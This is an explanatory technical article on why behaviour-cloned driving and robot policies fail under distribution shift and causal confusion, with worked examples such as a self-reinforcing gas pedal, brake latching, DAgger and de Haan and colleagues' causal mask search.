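# Why imitation learning without causal understanding fails in novel situations: the self-reinforcing gas pedal and related cases

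## Learning by copying, and what counts as a cause

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, usually a person. Engineers use these methods for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write rules for, and driving is the standard example. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the program learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert observed. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe behaviour cloning and imitation learning as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

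Prediction doesn't require knowledge of cause and effect. In recordings of human driving, the gas pedal goes down when the car speeds up, and a program can predict either event from the other. Which one causes the other matters once the program is driving, because its outputs then help determine its next inputs.

### The training objective

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Behaviour cloning starts from a set of recorded pairs, each an observation *o* with the expert's action *a*, and searches for the policy whose predictions lie closest to the recorded actions. With the squared difference as the measure of closeness, the objective is:

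minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ (π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here N is the number of records, π_θ is the policy, and θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The policy the search finds is the clone. For an expert who chooses among a few discrete actions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the objective in its most basic form as the share of recorded steps on which the policy's choice differs from the expert's.

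*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical kind of driving data. Each record holds a camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the driver's action, which can consist of steering angle, throttle and brake. The network also receives the car's current speed. For illustration, a record from a straight stretch of road might contain an image of an empty lane, the command "continue", a speed of 35 km/h, steering −0.02, throttle 0.40 and brake 0. If the network predicts a steering value of 0.01 for this record, the difference adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the total error, which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. This total is calculated only from predicted and recorded actions, so it does not measure whether the car would stay in its lane, avoid collisions or reach its destination.

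### Held-out error and closed-loop performance

Engineers can judge a clone by its held-out error, which is its prediction error on expert recordings kept out of training, or by its closed-loop performance, which is how well it drives when its own actions affect what it observes next. Closed-loop performance takes more work to measure because the clone has to drive.

In most of machine learning, a low held-out error is good evidence that a program will work. Codevilla and colleagues found that this link is surprisingly weak for driving. They trained a varied set of steering networks, let each one drive in a simulated town, and compared driving quality with prediction error. Two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Part of the reason is that an average error doesn't show whether successive errors cancel or add up. Suppose one clone alternates between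 steering 0.02 too far left and 0.02 too far right, while another always steers 0.02 too far right. Their squared errors are identical, but the first weaves a little around the expert's path and the second drifts steadily out of its lane.

Recent systems show the same gap. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an existing driving program to closed-loop use, training longer on recordings gave the lowest position error in its group of variants but also added the most at-fault failures, although the overall driving score did not change measurably. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real vehicle, the policy with the smallest steering error did not follow the path most closely. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases on a benchmark of 28 kinds of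 safety-critical events, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules, and that gains in scores on recordings did not reliably carry over to the benchmark.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that low held-out error is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. It may not even be necessary. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, Park and Levine kept training long after the held-out loss had reached its minimum and begun to rise, and the final success rate was well above the rate at that minimum. Their loss is specific to the type of network they used. The squared error of the actions tracked success better, but it also leveled off while success kept rising.

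### Why the clone's inputs change

In ordinary prediction tasks, such as labeling photographs, a program's output does not affect which input comes next, so engineers can assume that the inputs it receives in use resemble those in training. This assumption fails for a driving clone from its first output. The clone steers slightly differently from the expert, so the car ends up in a slightly different position, and the next image shows the road from a place the expert may never have been. The clone has had little or no training on images like this, so its next error may well be larger.

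Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used. It is called covariate shift when only the inputs change and the right answer to each input stays the same.

The concern dates from the start of neural-network driving. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small network, trained on 1,200 artificial road images, that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-metre woodland path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that a future version learning from a human driver would need more than examples of accurate driving. It would also have to see how to return to the road centre after a mistake. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* later reported that the human-taught version took under five minutes to train.

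In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) later measured the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, they trained a clone on a human player's steering and counted how often the kart fell off. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. Its clone often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed how to get free.

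J. Andrew Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, rules out overfitting as the reason the clone drove the kart off the road. An overfitted program memorises its training data and fails on anything new, but the clone's error on held-out data was close to its training error.

### How errors compound

A short calculation shows how much damage a small error rate can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty of 1 if the car is lost and 0 otherwise. The clone errs with probability *e* per step in situations that the expert visits. Assume the worst case, in which the clone never recovers from its first error.

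For the first error to come at step *t*, the clone must act correctly *t* − 1 times and then err, which has probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). From then on it loses all remaining steps, T − t + 1 of them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these products over all possible values of *t*:

expected cost = Σₜ (T − t + 1) · e(1 − e)^(t−1)

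As long as eT is small, the sum is close to eT²/2. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, it comes to 4.9 lost steps. Now suppose a second clone recovers at once from every error and errs no more often off the expert's path than on it. Its expected loss is 0.001 at each of the 100 steps, or Te = 0.1 in total. The two clones have the same error rate on the expert's recordings, but the first loses about fifty times as much as the second. Doubling the length of the task raises the losses to 18.8 and 0.2, which is nearly four times as much for the clone that cannot recover and twice as much for the other.

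The general result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If J is the expected total cost of a policy, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

With the numbers above, this ceiling is 10 lost steps, about twice the sum. The theorem defines *e* as an average over all the steps, so the errors can fall anywhere in the task. Suppose the clone errs with probability 0.1 at the very first step and never afterwards on the expert's path. The average is still 0.001, but one run in ten now loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is exactly 10.

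It matters a good deal which situations the error rate refers to. In the quadratic bound, *e* is the clone's error rate in the situations that the *expert* brings about, as Ross and colleagues confirm when they restate the theorem. Held-out error estimates this quantity. Their companion result for a clone that can recover is

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Here *e* is the error rate in the situations that the *clone* brings about. The letter is the same, but the quantity is different, and no amount of expert recording measures it directly. A task that forgives mistakes (a small *u*) therefore gives little protection to a clone that has never practised in the places where its mistakes take it.

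Both bounds describe worst cases. In newer theoretical work, Foster and colleagues find milder growth under some conditions, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds exponential growth under others.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy that follows from the second bound, training the clone with data from situations it brings about itself (on-policy data). The simplest form of their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows.

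1. Record the expert and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone on the whole, and return to step 2.

During step 2, the clone stays in control. Bagnell explains that the expert's corrections are added to the data set but don't steer the car, so the car drifts to the edge of the road and the data then include what the expert would do there. On the floating track, Ross and colleagues added one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds their policy never fell off. According to Bagnell, ordinary cloning averaged three or four falls per lap with the same number of examples.

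If the learner can fit the growing data set with a small error, DAgger guarantees that at least one policy in the series will do well, though not necessarily the last one. It also requires an expert who can answer questions about situations they would never have entered.

### Cause, confounder and intervention

The bounds count errors regardless of their source. A cloned policy may err because an image was blurred, or because it relies on a nuisance correlate, an input that was correlated with the expert's action in the recordings but didn't influence it. Distinguishing nuisance correlates from causes requires a notion of causation. This field usually represents causation with a graph, in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) applies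 such graphs to cloned policies.

A graph with three nodes is enough to show the difficulty. Rain makes a driver switch on the wipers, and rain makes the driver slow down:

wipers ← rain → slow driving

Rain is a confounder here, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. It affects both wipers and speed, but neither of these directly causes the other. If the learner can't observe the rain, it is an unobserved confounder.

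Suppose there are 1,000 recorded moments, half of them in rain. The wipers are on in 90% of the rainy moments and 10% of the dry ones. The driver goes slowly in 80% of the rainy moments and 20% of the dry ones, and within each kind of weather the wipers make no difference to that. The wipers are then on in 450 rainy moments and 50 dry ones, 500 in all. The driver is slow in 360 of the rainy ones and 10 of the dry ones. So among the moments with the wipers on, the share of slow driving is 370 out of 500:

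p(slow | wipers on) = 0.74

The same count for moments with the wipers off gives 0.26. A clone whose only input is the state of the wipers will learn to go slowly when they are on, and will match the driver's choice in 74% of held-out moments.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes are doing. The notation is do(x). On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the rest as it was. If a passenger plays with the switch, the arrow from rain to wipers disappears, and the state of the wipers carries no information about the weather. The driver still responds to the rain, which falls half the time:

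p(slow | do(wipers on)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The probability under do(wipers off) is also 0.50, so the wipers have no effect on the driver's speed. The clone still slows down whenever the wipers move, and its agreement with the driver falls from 74% to chance level. The probabilities in the recordings and under the intervention are both averages over rain and dry weather. In the recordings, rain is likely when the wipers are on, so rainy moments get a weight of 0.9, whereas under the intervention rain keeps its ordinary weight of 0.5.

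This is more than a covariate shift, because the relation between moving wipers and the driver's behaviour has changed. Moving wipers were already common in the training data, and more recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise. If the clone could also detect rain, the best prediction would use the rain alone, but where rain is hard to see in a camera image, the training objective rewards relying on the wipers.

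A cloned driver changes its own inputs by driving, without anyone else intervening. De Haan and colleagues treat the recent past as the confounder, because the previous situation and the action taken in it shape all of the policy's current inputs. Some of those inputs cause the expert to act and others do not, but they vary together because they share a history. That history contains the expert's actions in the recordings, but the clone's actions once the clone is driving. The car's current acceleration, for example, then reflects the clone's last output rather than a person's judgement of the road a moment earlier. De Haan and colleagues model this shift as an intervention on the inputs, and argue that a policy stays reliable under any such shift only if it depends solely on the true causes of the expert's actions.

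## The gas pedal that answers its own acceleration

A car's acceleration is a nuisance correlate that a driving clone can itself produce. In recordings of human driving, acceleration is a good predictor of whether the driver is pressing the gas pedal, because people usually hold the pedal down for several seconds while the car speeds up. If a clone relies on this correlation when it drives, any gain in speed makes it press the pedal, which speeds the car up further and makes it press again.

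The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. The accelerator version of the problem doesn't seem to have a published source, but closely related versions involving the brake do.

### Two rules that fit the same recordings

Suppose a car takes ten readings a second. At each reading the driver sets the pedal to

a = α(v* − v)

where v is the car's speed, v* is the speed the driver wants, and α is how strongly the driver reacts to the difference. The pedal is on the floor at a = 1, and a negative value means braking. The car obeys

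v(next) = v + k·a

where k is the speed that a full press adds between one reading and the next.

Engineers call the driver's rule a proportional controller, and real systems use close relatives of it. *Imitation Learning for End to End Vehicle Longitudinal Control with Forward Camera* (George, Buhet and colleagues, 2018) describes a test car in which a neural network chooses a speed and a related controller turns it into commands to accelerate or slow down.

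Let α be 0.1 per m/s and k be 0.5 m/s. Then kα = 0.05, so each reading closes 5% of the gap between v and v*. A driver who is doing 24 m/s (86 km/h) and wants to do 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a flat road leaves this recording:

| Reading | Speed (m/s) | Speed gained since last reading (m/s) | Driver's pedal | 1.9 × speed gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0000 | – | 0.1000 | – |
| 2 | 24.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0950 | 0.0950 |
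| 3 | 24.0975 | 0.0475 | 0.0903 | 0.0903 |
| 4 | 24.1426 | 0.0451 | 0.0857 | 0.0857 |

The last column is a second rule for the pedal:

a = (0.95/k) × (speed gained since the last reading)

With k = 0.5, the factor 0.95/k is 1.9. From the second reading onward, this rule predicts the driver's pedal position exactly for every starting speed and every v*, as long as v* stays constant during the recording. This works because the gap shrinks to 95% of its size at each reading, so each pedal position is 95% of the previous one. The speed gained since the last reading is k times the previous position, so dividing the gain by k recovers that position, and multiplying by 0.95 gives the new one.

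The second rule therefore lets a clone repeat its last action without seeing it. Repeating the action is even easier for a clone that does see it. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023), which models how drivers follow the car ahead, notes that a policy whose inputs include the driver's previous controls is likely to just repeat them once it drives, because a driver's controls hardly change from one moment to the next.

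The driver's rule corrects any difference between the speed and v*, while the second rule doesn't contain v*. Even so, a clone that follows the second rule would pass a driving test on the road where the recordings come from. If a person makes the first press at 24 m/s and then hands over, the clone presses the pedal exactly as the person would have, and the car levels off at 25 m/s. The car levels off there only because the speed gains of 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and so on happen to add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1 m/s.

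Any weighted average of the two rules fits the recordings equally well, so the training objective doesn't determine which one the learner adopts. That depends on details such as the scale of the inputs. Engineers often rescale inputs to the same spread, which would make the gap and the speed gain identical in these recordings. A linear policy that starts with both weights at zero would then weight the two rules equally.

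### A hill and a stronger engine

Suppose the car is cruising at 25 m/s, with the pedal at zero, when the road begins to slope down by one metre in a hundred. Gravity then adds about 0.01 m/s between readings, so at the next reading the car is going 0.01 m/s too fast. The driver's rule brakes slightly (−0.001), while the clone's rule applies a little gas (0.019).

Under the driver's rule, the speed rises until the braking cancels the slope. This happens when 0.05 times the excess speed equals 0.01, so the car settles 0.2 m/s too fast. Under the clone's rule, each gain in speed is 0.95 times the previous gain plus 0.01 from the slope. The gains therefore rise toward the solution of g = 0.95g + 0.01, which is 0.2 m/s per reading. That is a steady acceleration of 2 m/s², of which the slope supplies only 0.1. The pedal settles at 38% of its travel while the car keeps accelerating. After ten seconds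 the clone's car is going 41 m/s, or 148 km/h.

A change in the car can do as much harm as a change in the road. Suppose the car starts at 24 m/s on the flat road, but its engine is 10% more responsive, so the same pedal position adds 10% more speed. The driver's rule now closes 5.5% of the gap per reading instead of 5%, and the car still converges on 25 m/s. With the clone, each gain in speed is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 times the one before. Over fifty readings, or five seconds, the car's acceleration grows by a factor of 1.045⁵⁰, or about nine, from 0.55 to 5 m/s². The pedal reaches the floor after 5.3 seconds.

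Speeds in m/s, with v* = 25:

| Seconds | Flat road, usual engine: driver and clone | Downhill: driver | Downhill: clone | Stronger engine: driver | Stronger engine: clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| 1 | 24.40 | 25.08 | 25.48 | 24.43 | 24.68 |
| 3 | 24.79 | 25.16 | 28.02 | 24.82 | 27.36 |
| 5 | 24.92 | 25.18 | 31.49 | 24.94 | 33.82 |

After one second with the stronger engine, the clone is closer to the desired speed than the driver is, so it would do better on a very short test. The clone passes 25 m/s after 1.4 seconds, with the pedal still going down.

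A clone that mixes the two rules fails more mildly. On the hill it settles at a constant speed, which is too high by 0.2 m/s divided by the share of the driver's rule in the mixture. The excess is 0.4 m/s with a half share and 2 m/s with a tenth. With the stronger engine, a share of about 4% is enough to prevent the runaway. So in this model a clone can rely heavily on the nuisance correlate and still drive tolerably, as long as it also reacts to the gap.

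### Loop gain

The clone's behaviour depends mainly on its loop gain, the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks each time it passes from action to observation and back. Suppose a gust of wind adds 0.1 m/s to the car's speed between two readings. With the usual engine, the clone responds with a pedal position of 0.19, which adds 0.095 m/s by the next reading, so the loop gain is 0.095/0.1 = 0.95.

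When the loop gain is below 1, each response is weaker than the last and the acceleration dies away. At a loop gain of 0.95, the car speeds up for a few seconds after the gust and then holds a speed 2 m/s higher than before, because 0.1 + 0.095 + 0.09025 and so on add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.95). The car stays at that speed because the clone's rule has no desired speed to return to. The driver's rule shrinks the error in speed by 5% per reading, so the effect of the gust disappears. A low loop gain can also make the clone stop accelerating too early. If the engine is 10% less responsive than usual, the loop gain is 0.855, and a clone that starts at 24 m/s stops accelerating at 24.3 m/s and never reaches 25.

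If the engine were about 5% more responsive than usual, the loop gain would be exactly 1. The car would then gain another 0.1 m/s at every reading after the gust, accelerating at 1 m/s² along a flat road for no reason a passenger could see. On the downhill road, the acceleration itself would rise by 1 m/s² every second.

Above 1, each response is larger than the one before. At 1.045 the acceleration doubles every 1.6 seconds, so even the smallest disturbance eventually puts the pedal on the floor. A gust from the front would instead lead to harder and harder braking.

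The loop gain can rise without a new engine. *Modeling and Control with Local Linearizing Nadaraya Watson Regression* (2008) models a simulated car in which a full press gives the most acceleration at low speed. A clone trained on such a car at motorway speeds would have a higher loop gain in town, because the same pedal position would give more acceleration. The loop gain would also double, to 1.9, if the computer took five readings a second instead of ten, because each press would last twice as long and add twice as much speed. At that rate, the driver's rule would only close 10% of the gap at each reading.

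The 2008 model includes drag, which the gas-pedal car leaves out. Its simulated car slows noticeably above 60 km/h without gas and reaches about 180 km/h at most. In a real car, drag would eventually stop the runaway acceleration. Drag also means that a driver needs some gas to hold a steady speed, when the car isn't accelerating. If the drag is constant, adding a constant to the second rule makes it fit the flat-road recordings exactly again. Drag that varies with speed would make the fit inexact, but the error would be small over a narrow range of speeds.

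### Why held-out error reveals none of this

We can plot each recorded moment as a point, with the gap v* − v on one axis and the speed just gained on the other. On the flat road with the usual engine, every point after the first reading lies on the line where the gain is 1/19 of the gap. The two rules give the same pedal position everywhere on this line and nowhere else. Held-out recordings from the same road and car also lie on the line, so both rules have zero held-out error, and a thousand more hours of such driving would not change that. Recordings that include hills would contain points off the line.

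The slope is a causal intervention on the speed gain. In the recordings, only the driver's pedal could produce a gain, so a gain was reliable evidence of what the driver wanted. On the slope, gravity produces a gain without any driver wanting it. At the first moment on the hill, the gain is 0.01 m/s and the gap is −0.01 m/s, a combination that never occurs in the recordings.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a similar but more severe result. They construct two systems, each with its own expert and a state with two coordinates. Either system would settle down if left alone. The recordings contain movement only along the second coordinate, where the two systems and their experts are indistinguishable. Along the first coordinate, each expert's rule would make the other system unstable. No matter how a linear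 clone that matches the recordings reacts to the first coordinate, a deviation along it grows by a constant factor at every step in at least one of the systems. In one version of the example, that factor is at least 1.125. The gas-pedal car is an easier case, because the driver's own rule works on the hill and with the stronger engine, whereas no linear rule that fits these recordings is safe in both systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a neural network on a more complex version, it strayed further from the expert's path as training went on, even though its held-out error kept falling.

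In recordings of real traffic, simple cues from a car's own motion predict the driver's path well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving. They trained a small network to predict where the human driver would take the car over the next three seconds, using only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle (its heading), plus a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a full planning system that used cameras as well as the same kind of information about its own motion. Without the motion information, VAD's error rose to 1.25 m, whereas replacing all its camera images with blank ones made little difference to its plans.

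This is possible because the recorded speed and acceleration came from a person who was watching the road. Almost three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually right. Li and colleagues did find that the small network did worse on one measure. Its planned paths crossed the edge of the road more often than those of UniAD, another camera-based planner. But because the tests used recordings, none of the plans moved a car, so the results can't show whether a loop would form.

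In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave VAD false speeds while it drove in a simulator. It completed 16.9% of its test routes with the true speed, 7.3% when the speed input was 1.5 times the true speed, and 3.5% when the input was always zero. Tang and colleagues describe planners of this kind as driving by inertia. Their own design keeps information about the car's motion out of the part that interprets the scene. It did better than VAD at every false speed except 100 m/s, where neither system completed any routes, but it also completed only half as many routes when the speed input was 1.5 times the true speed as it did with the correct input.

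These drops are weaker evidence than they look. The driver's rule in the gas-pedal model uses speed properly, yet it would brake hard if the speedometer read 37.5 m/s at a true speed of 25 m/s. A planner that fails when given a false speed depends on speed, but it may be using it properly. The blank-camera result is stronger evidence, because a planner that based its decisions on the road could hardly stay accurate without camera images.

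Held-out error can also fail to reveal that a speed controller is dangerous when the controller has no motion inputs. George and colleagues trained their network on camera images alone. For some versions, they added altered images, including zoomed-in views that imitated stopping too close to the car in front. Errors on recorded drives were similar with and without the altered images, but the version trained without them made dangerous mistakes on the road and in simulation, and a person had to intervene. The recordings contained no late or emergency braking, so errors on them didn't measure how the network would behave when it needed to brake late.

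### The same loop with the brake

The closest published example to the gas-pedal car is in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), where a car learns from a human driver how to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If the trained car brakes once by mistake, that mistake becomes the previous action at the next step, and the car keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues call this latching.

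An action can return to the policy directly as an input, like in the yellow-light example, or indirectly through its effect on the car. The gas-pedal clone shows that the indirect route is enough to create a feedback loop. Removing the previous action from a clone's inputs therefore doesn't break the loop if the clone can still infer that action from the car's speed.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018), which describes a network that plans a car's path, gives an example of a clone that fails to stop. A network that sees the car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the recordings the human driver has always begun to brake. When that network drives, nobody has begun to brake, so it never stops. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) report the opposite failure. When they gave a real car's policy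 the car's current speed, the clone stayed at a standstill because the car was already stationary.

The gas-pedal model reproduces the missed stop if the desired speed changes during a recording. Suppose a sign lowers v* to 20 m/s while the driver is cruising at 25. The driver's rule sets the pedal to −0.5, which is firm braking, but the second rule gives zero because the car hasn't yet lost any speed. By the next reading, the driver's braking has slowed the car by 0.25 m/s, and the second rule gives −0.475, again exactly matching the driver. If such a change happens once a minute, the second rule is wrong at one reading in 600, and its mean squared error is 0.25/600, or about 0.0004. That is the only reading at which the driver responds to the sign. A clone that gets it wrong while driving never starts to brake, so it continues past the sign at 25 m/s.

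## The brake light on the dashboard

The gas-pedal clone infers its last action from the car's speed, but some dashboards show the driver's last action directly. De Haan and colleagues introduce their paper with a car whose dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. They imagine two clones with the same network, trained on the same recordings. One receives the whole camera image, including the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the clone with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is on.

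In this thought experiment, training would favour the light because copying it can produce fewer errors than looking for pedestrians. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments, and the driver brakes 50 times, for 20 moments each time. The light in each image shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. A clone that copies the light is wrong at the first moment of each braking and the first moment after it, which makes 100 errors, or 1%. A clone that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 2% of the moments has twice the held-out error. But once it is driving, the clone that copies the light never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

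In ordinary prediction with plenty of data, an extra input rarely does much harm. So when a clone drives worse with more information, de Haan and colleagues treat that as a telltale symptom of causal misidentification, which their title calls causal confusion. The clone relies on nuisance correlates instead of the causes of the expert's actions.

### The causal graph

At each time step, the graph has a node for every input (X₁, X₂ and so on), one for the expert's action A, and one for the confounder Z, which consists of the previous inputs and the previous action. For the car, it looks like this:

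Z → pedestrian in view → braking

Z → brake light

Z affects every input, but only some inputs affect the action, and the learner doesn't know which. Some researchers object that there is no hidden confounder, because the clone can see everything the expert's action depends on.

De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in the inputs as an intervention, which cuts the arrows from Z to those inputs. In the recordings above, the light is on at 1,000 moments and the driver is braking at 950 of them, so p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a faulty circuit switched the light on and off at random, the driver would still brake at 1,000 of the 10,000 moments, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) would both be 0.10. A policy that gets p(action | do(observation)) right for every observation must therefore ignore the light.

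Their proof that such a policy needs the correct graph assumes faithfulness, which means that every statistical independence reflects a missing arrow. The intervention removes the arrows from Z, so an input is related to the action only if an arrow runs from that input to the action. If two models give the same p(A | do(X)) for all inputs and actions, the same inputs are related to the action in both, so both models have the same arrows.

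The same assumption makes it hard to find the graph from recordings. Standard methods for discovering causes check whether an input adds any information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The expert's action depends on the car's position and velocity, and they added the previous action as a nuisance correlate. On their own, the two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance correlate carried 0.65. Once the past was known, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard method would conclude that none of the three is a cause. Faithfulness fails here because the simulator calculates position and velocity from the previous state and action, so they add no information to the past. Many real inputs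 have the same property, including anything that never changes, such as the frame of the windshield.

### Five tasks with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same recordings with two versions of the input. One version included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. The other version replaced the extra number with random noise and left the digit off the game screens.

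All the clones reached nearly zero error on held-out recordings. Clones that didn't see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of recordings grew. Clones that saw it needed many more recordings to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but earned less reward.

The two versions differ by a single number or digit, so that difference almost certainly caused the drop. The experiments can't show how often ordinary inputs contain something equally harmful, but de Haan and colleagues cite driving studies in which adding the car's history had the same effect.

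### Searching for the causes

The remedy finds the causes either by letting the clone act and using the reward it earns, or by asking the expert. It assumes that each input is either a cause or a nuisance, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.

1. Train one network for all the sets at once. For each training example, draw a mask G, which is a random list of n zeros and ones. Blank out the inputs that have a zero, and give the network the remaining inputs together with the mask.
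2. Choose a mask, keep it for a whole episode, and let the network act. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from the mask: reward ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ.
4. Draw another mask, favouring those with a high predicted reward, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the inputs with positive weights.

In symbols, step 1 is

minimise over φ: the average of ℓ(f_φ(X ⊙ G, G), A)

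where f_φ is the network, X ⊙ G stands for the inputs after blanking, and ℓ measures the prediction error. The network needs to see G because a blanked input would otherwise look the same as an input whose value happens to be zero.

MountainCar with the previous action has 3 inputs and 8 masks, but Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks. The linear model makes the search manageable because it only has to learn one weight per input and a constant. These invented rewards for MountainCar show how it works:

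| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | −150 |
| visible | visible | hidden | −120 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | −200 |
| visible | hidden | visible | −200 |
| hidden | visible | visible | −190 |
| visible | visible | visible | −180 |

On average, seeing the velocity adds 40 to the reward, seeing the position adds 10, and seeing the previous action subtracts 25. The linear model therefore keeps position and velocity, which is the best row in the table, even though it can't represent the fact that position only helps when velocity is visible too. It could choose wrongly if an input helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

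The other version of the method asks the expert what to do. The network acts under many different masks, and the program picks out the situations in which its actions vary most from mask to mask. For the car, one such situation would be a clear road with the brake light on. The expert gives the right action for each situation, and the program scores every mask by how well its predictions match the expert's answers. This method needs the answers only to identify the right mask, whereas DAgger needs them to train the policy itself.

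### How well the search worked

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward closed most of the gap within tens of episodes and found the correct inputs. MountainCar has only 8 masks, so tens of episodes are enough to try each one several times, which makes Hopper the better test of the linear model. Dropout, which here means training with random masks and then acting with every input visible, helped less on both tasks.

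Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. It trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Its learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action in the input, so causal confusion was not a problem for it. GAIL trains on situations that the policy itself brings about, although it doesn't look for causes.

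With expert queries, the search also found the correct inputs on both tasks and got higher rewards than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But the queries closed only part of the gap, and on Hopper GAIL did better in the end.

The Atari games needed an extra step because individual pixels can't be sorted into causes and nuisances. De Haan and colleagues trained an encoder to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that would each tend to describe a separate feature of the image. The encoding alone reduced reward somewhat. The search by reward recovered all the reward lost to the digit in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, measured against a clone that received encoded screens without the digit. Dropout helped only in UpNDown, and GAIL did no better than chance in any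 of the games. In Pong, changing the numbers that the search had rejected altered the digit in the reconstructed image but not the ball or paddles.

Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This is consistent with Codevilla and colleagues' finding that prediction error is only weakly related to driving quality.

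One experiment tested whether the inputs have to be separate (disentangled) by mixing MountainCar's three numbers with a fixed random rotation, so each new input contained some of the position, velocity and previous action. After 30 episodes, the search reached a reward of −145 with the mixed inputs, compared with −137 with the unmixed ones. With 20 expert queries, it reached −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the unmixed ones. Hiding any one of the mixed inputs removes some useful information about position and velocity along with the unwanted information about the previous action.

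Searching by reward also requires a measure of success, which imitation learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and it requires trying out bad masks. For a real car, one of those masks would show the clone only the brake light.

### Distractors on the table

Robot arms that learn from camera images have the same problem, because a picture of a cluttered table contains many things that might predict the expert's action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the masking method to a simulated robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and hands it to the other. In the training scenes, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table, and in the test scenes they were gone. ACT, a standard cloned policy that predicts a sequence of actions at once, completed 89% of transfers with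 the extra cubes present and 23% without them. With a mask chosen by reward, the figures were 96% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues mask 153,600 image features and argue that these don't have to be disentangled. They prove that the expert's rule can still be identified when inputs influence each other. Their ablations suggest that the search matters but that masking itself accounts for part of the improvement, since a random mask raised the success rate without the cubes to 48%. Making all the features visible lowered it to 2%, probably because random masks almost never leave every feature visible in training.

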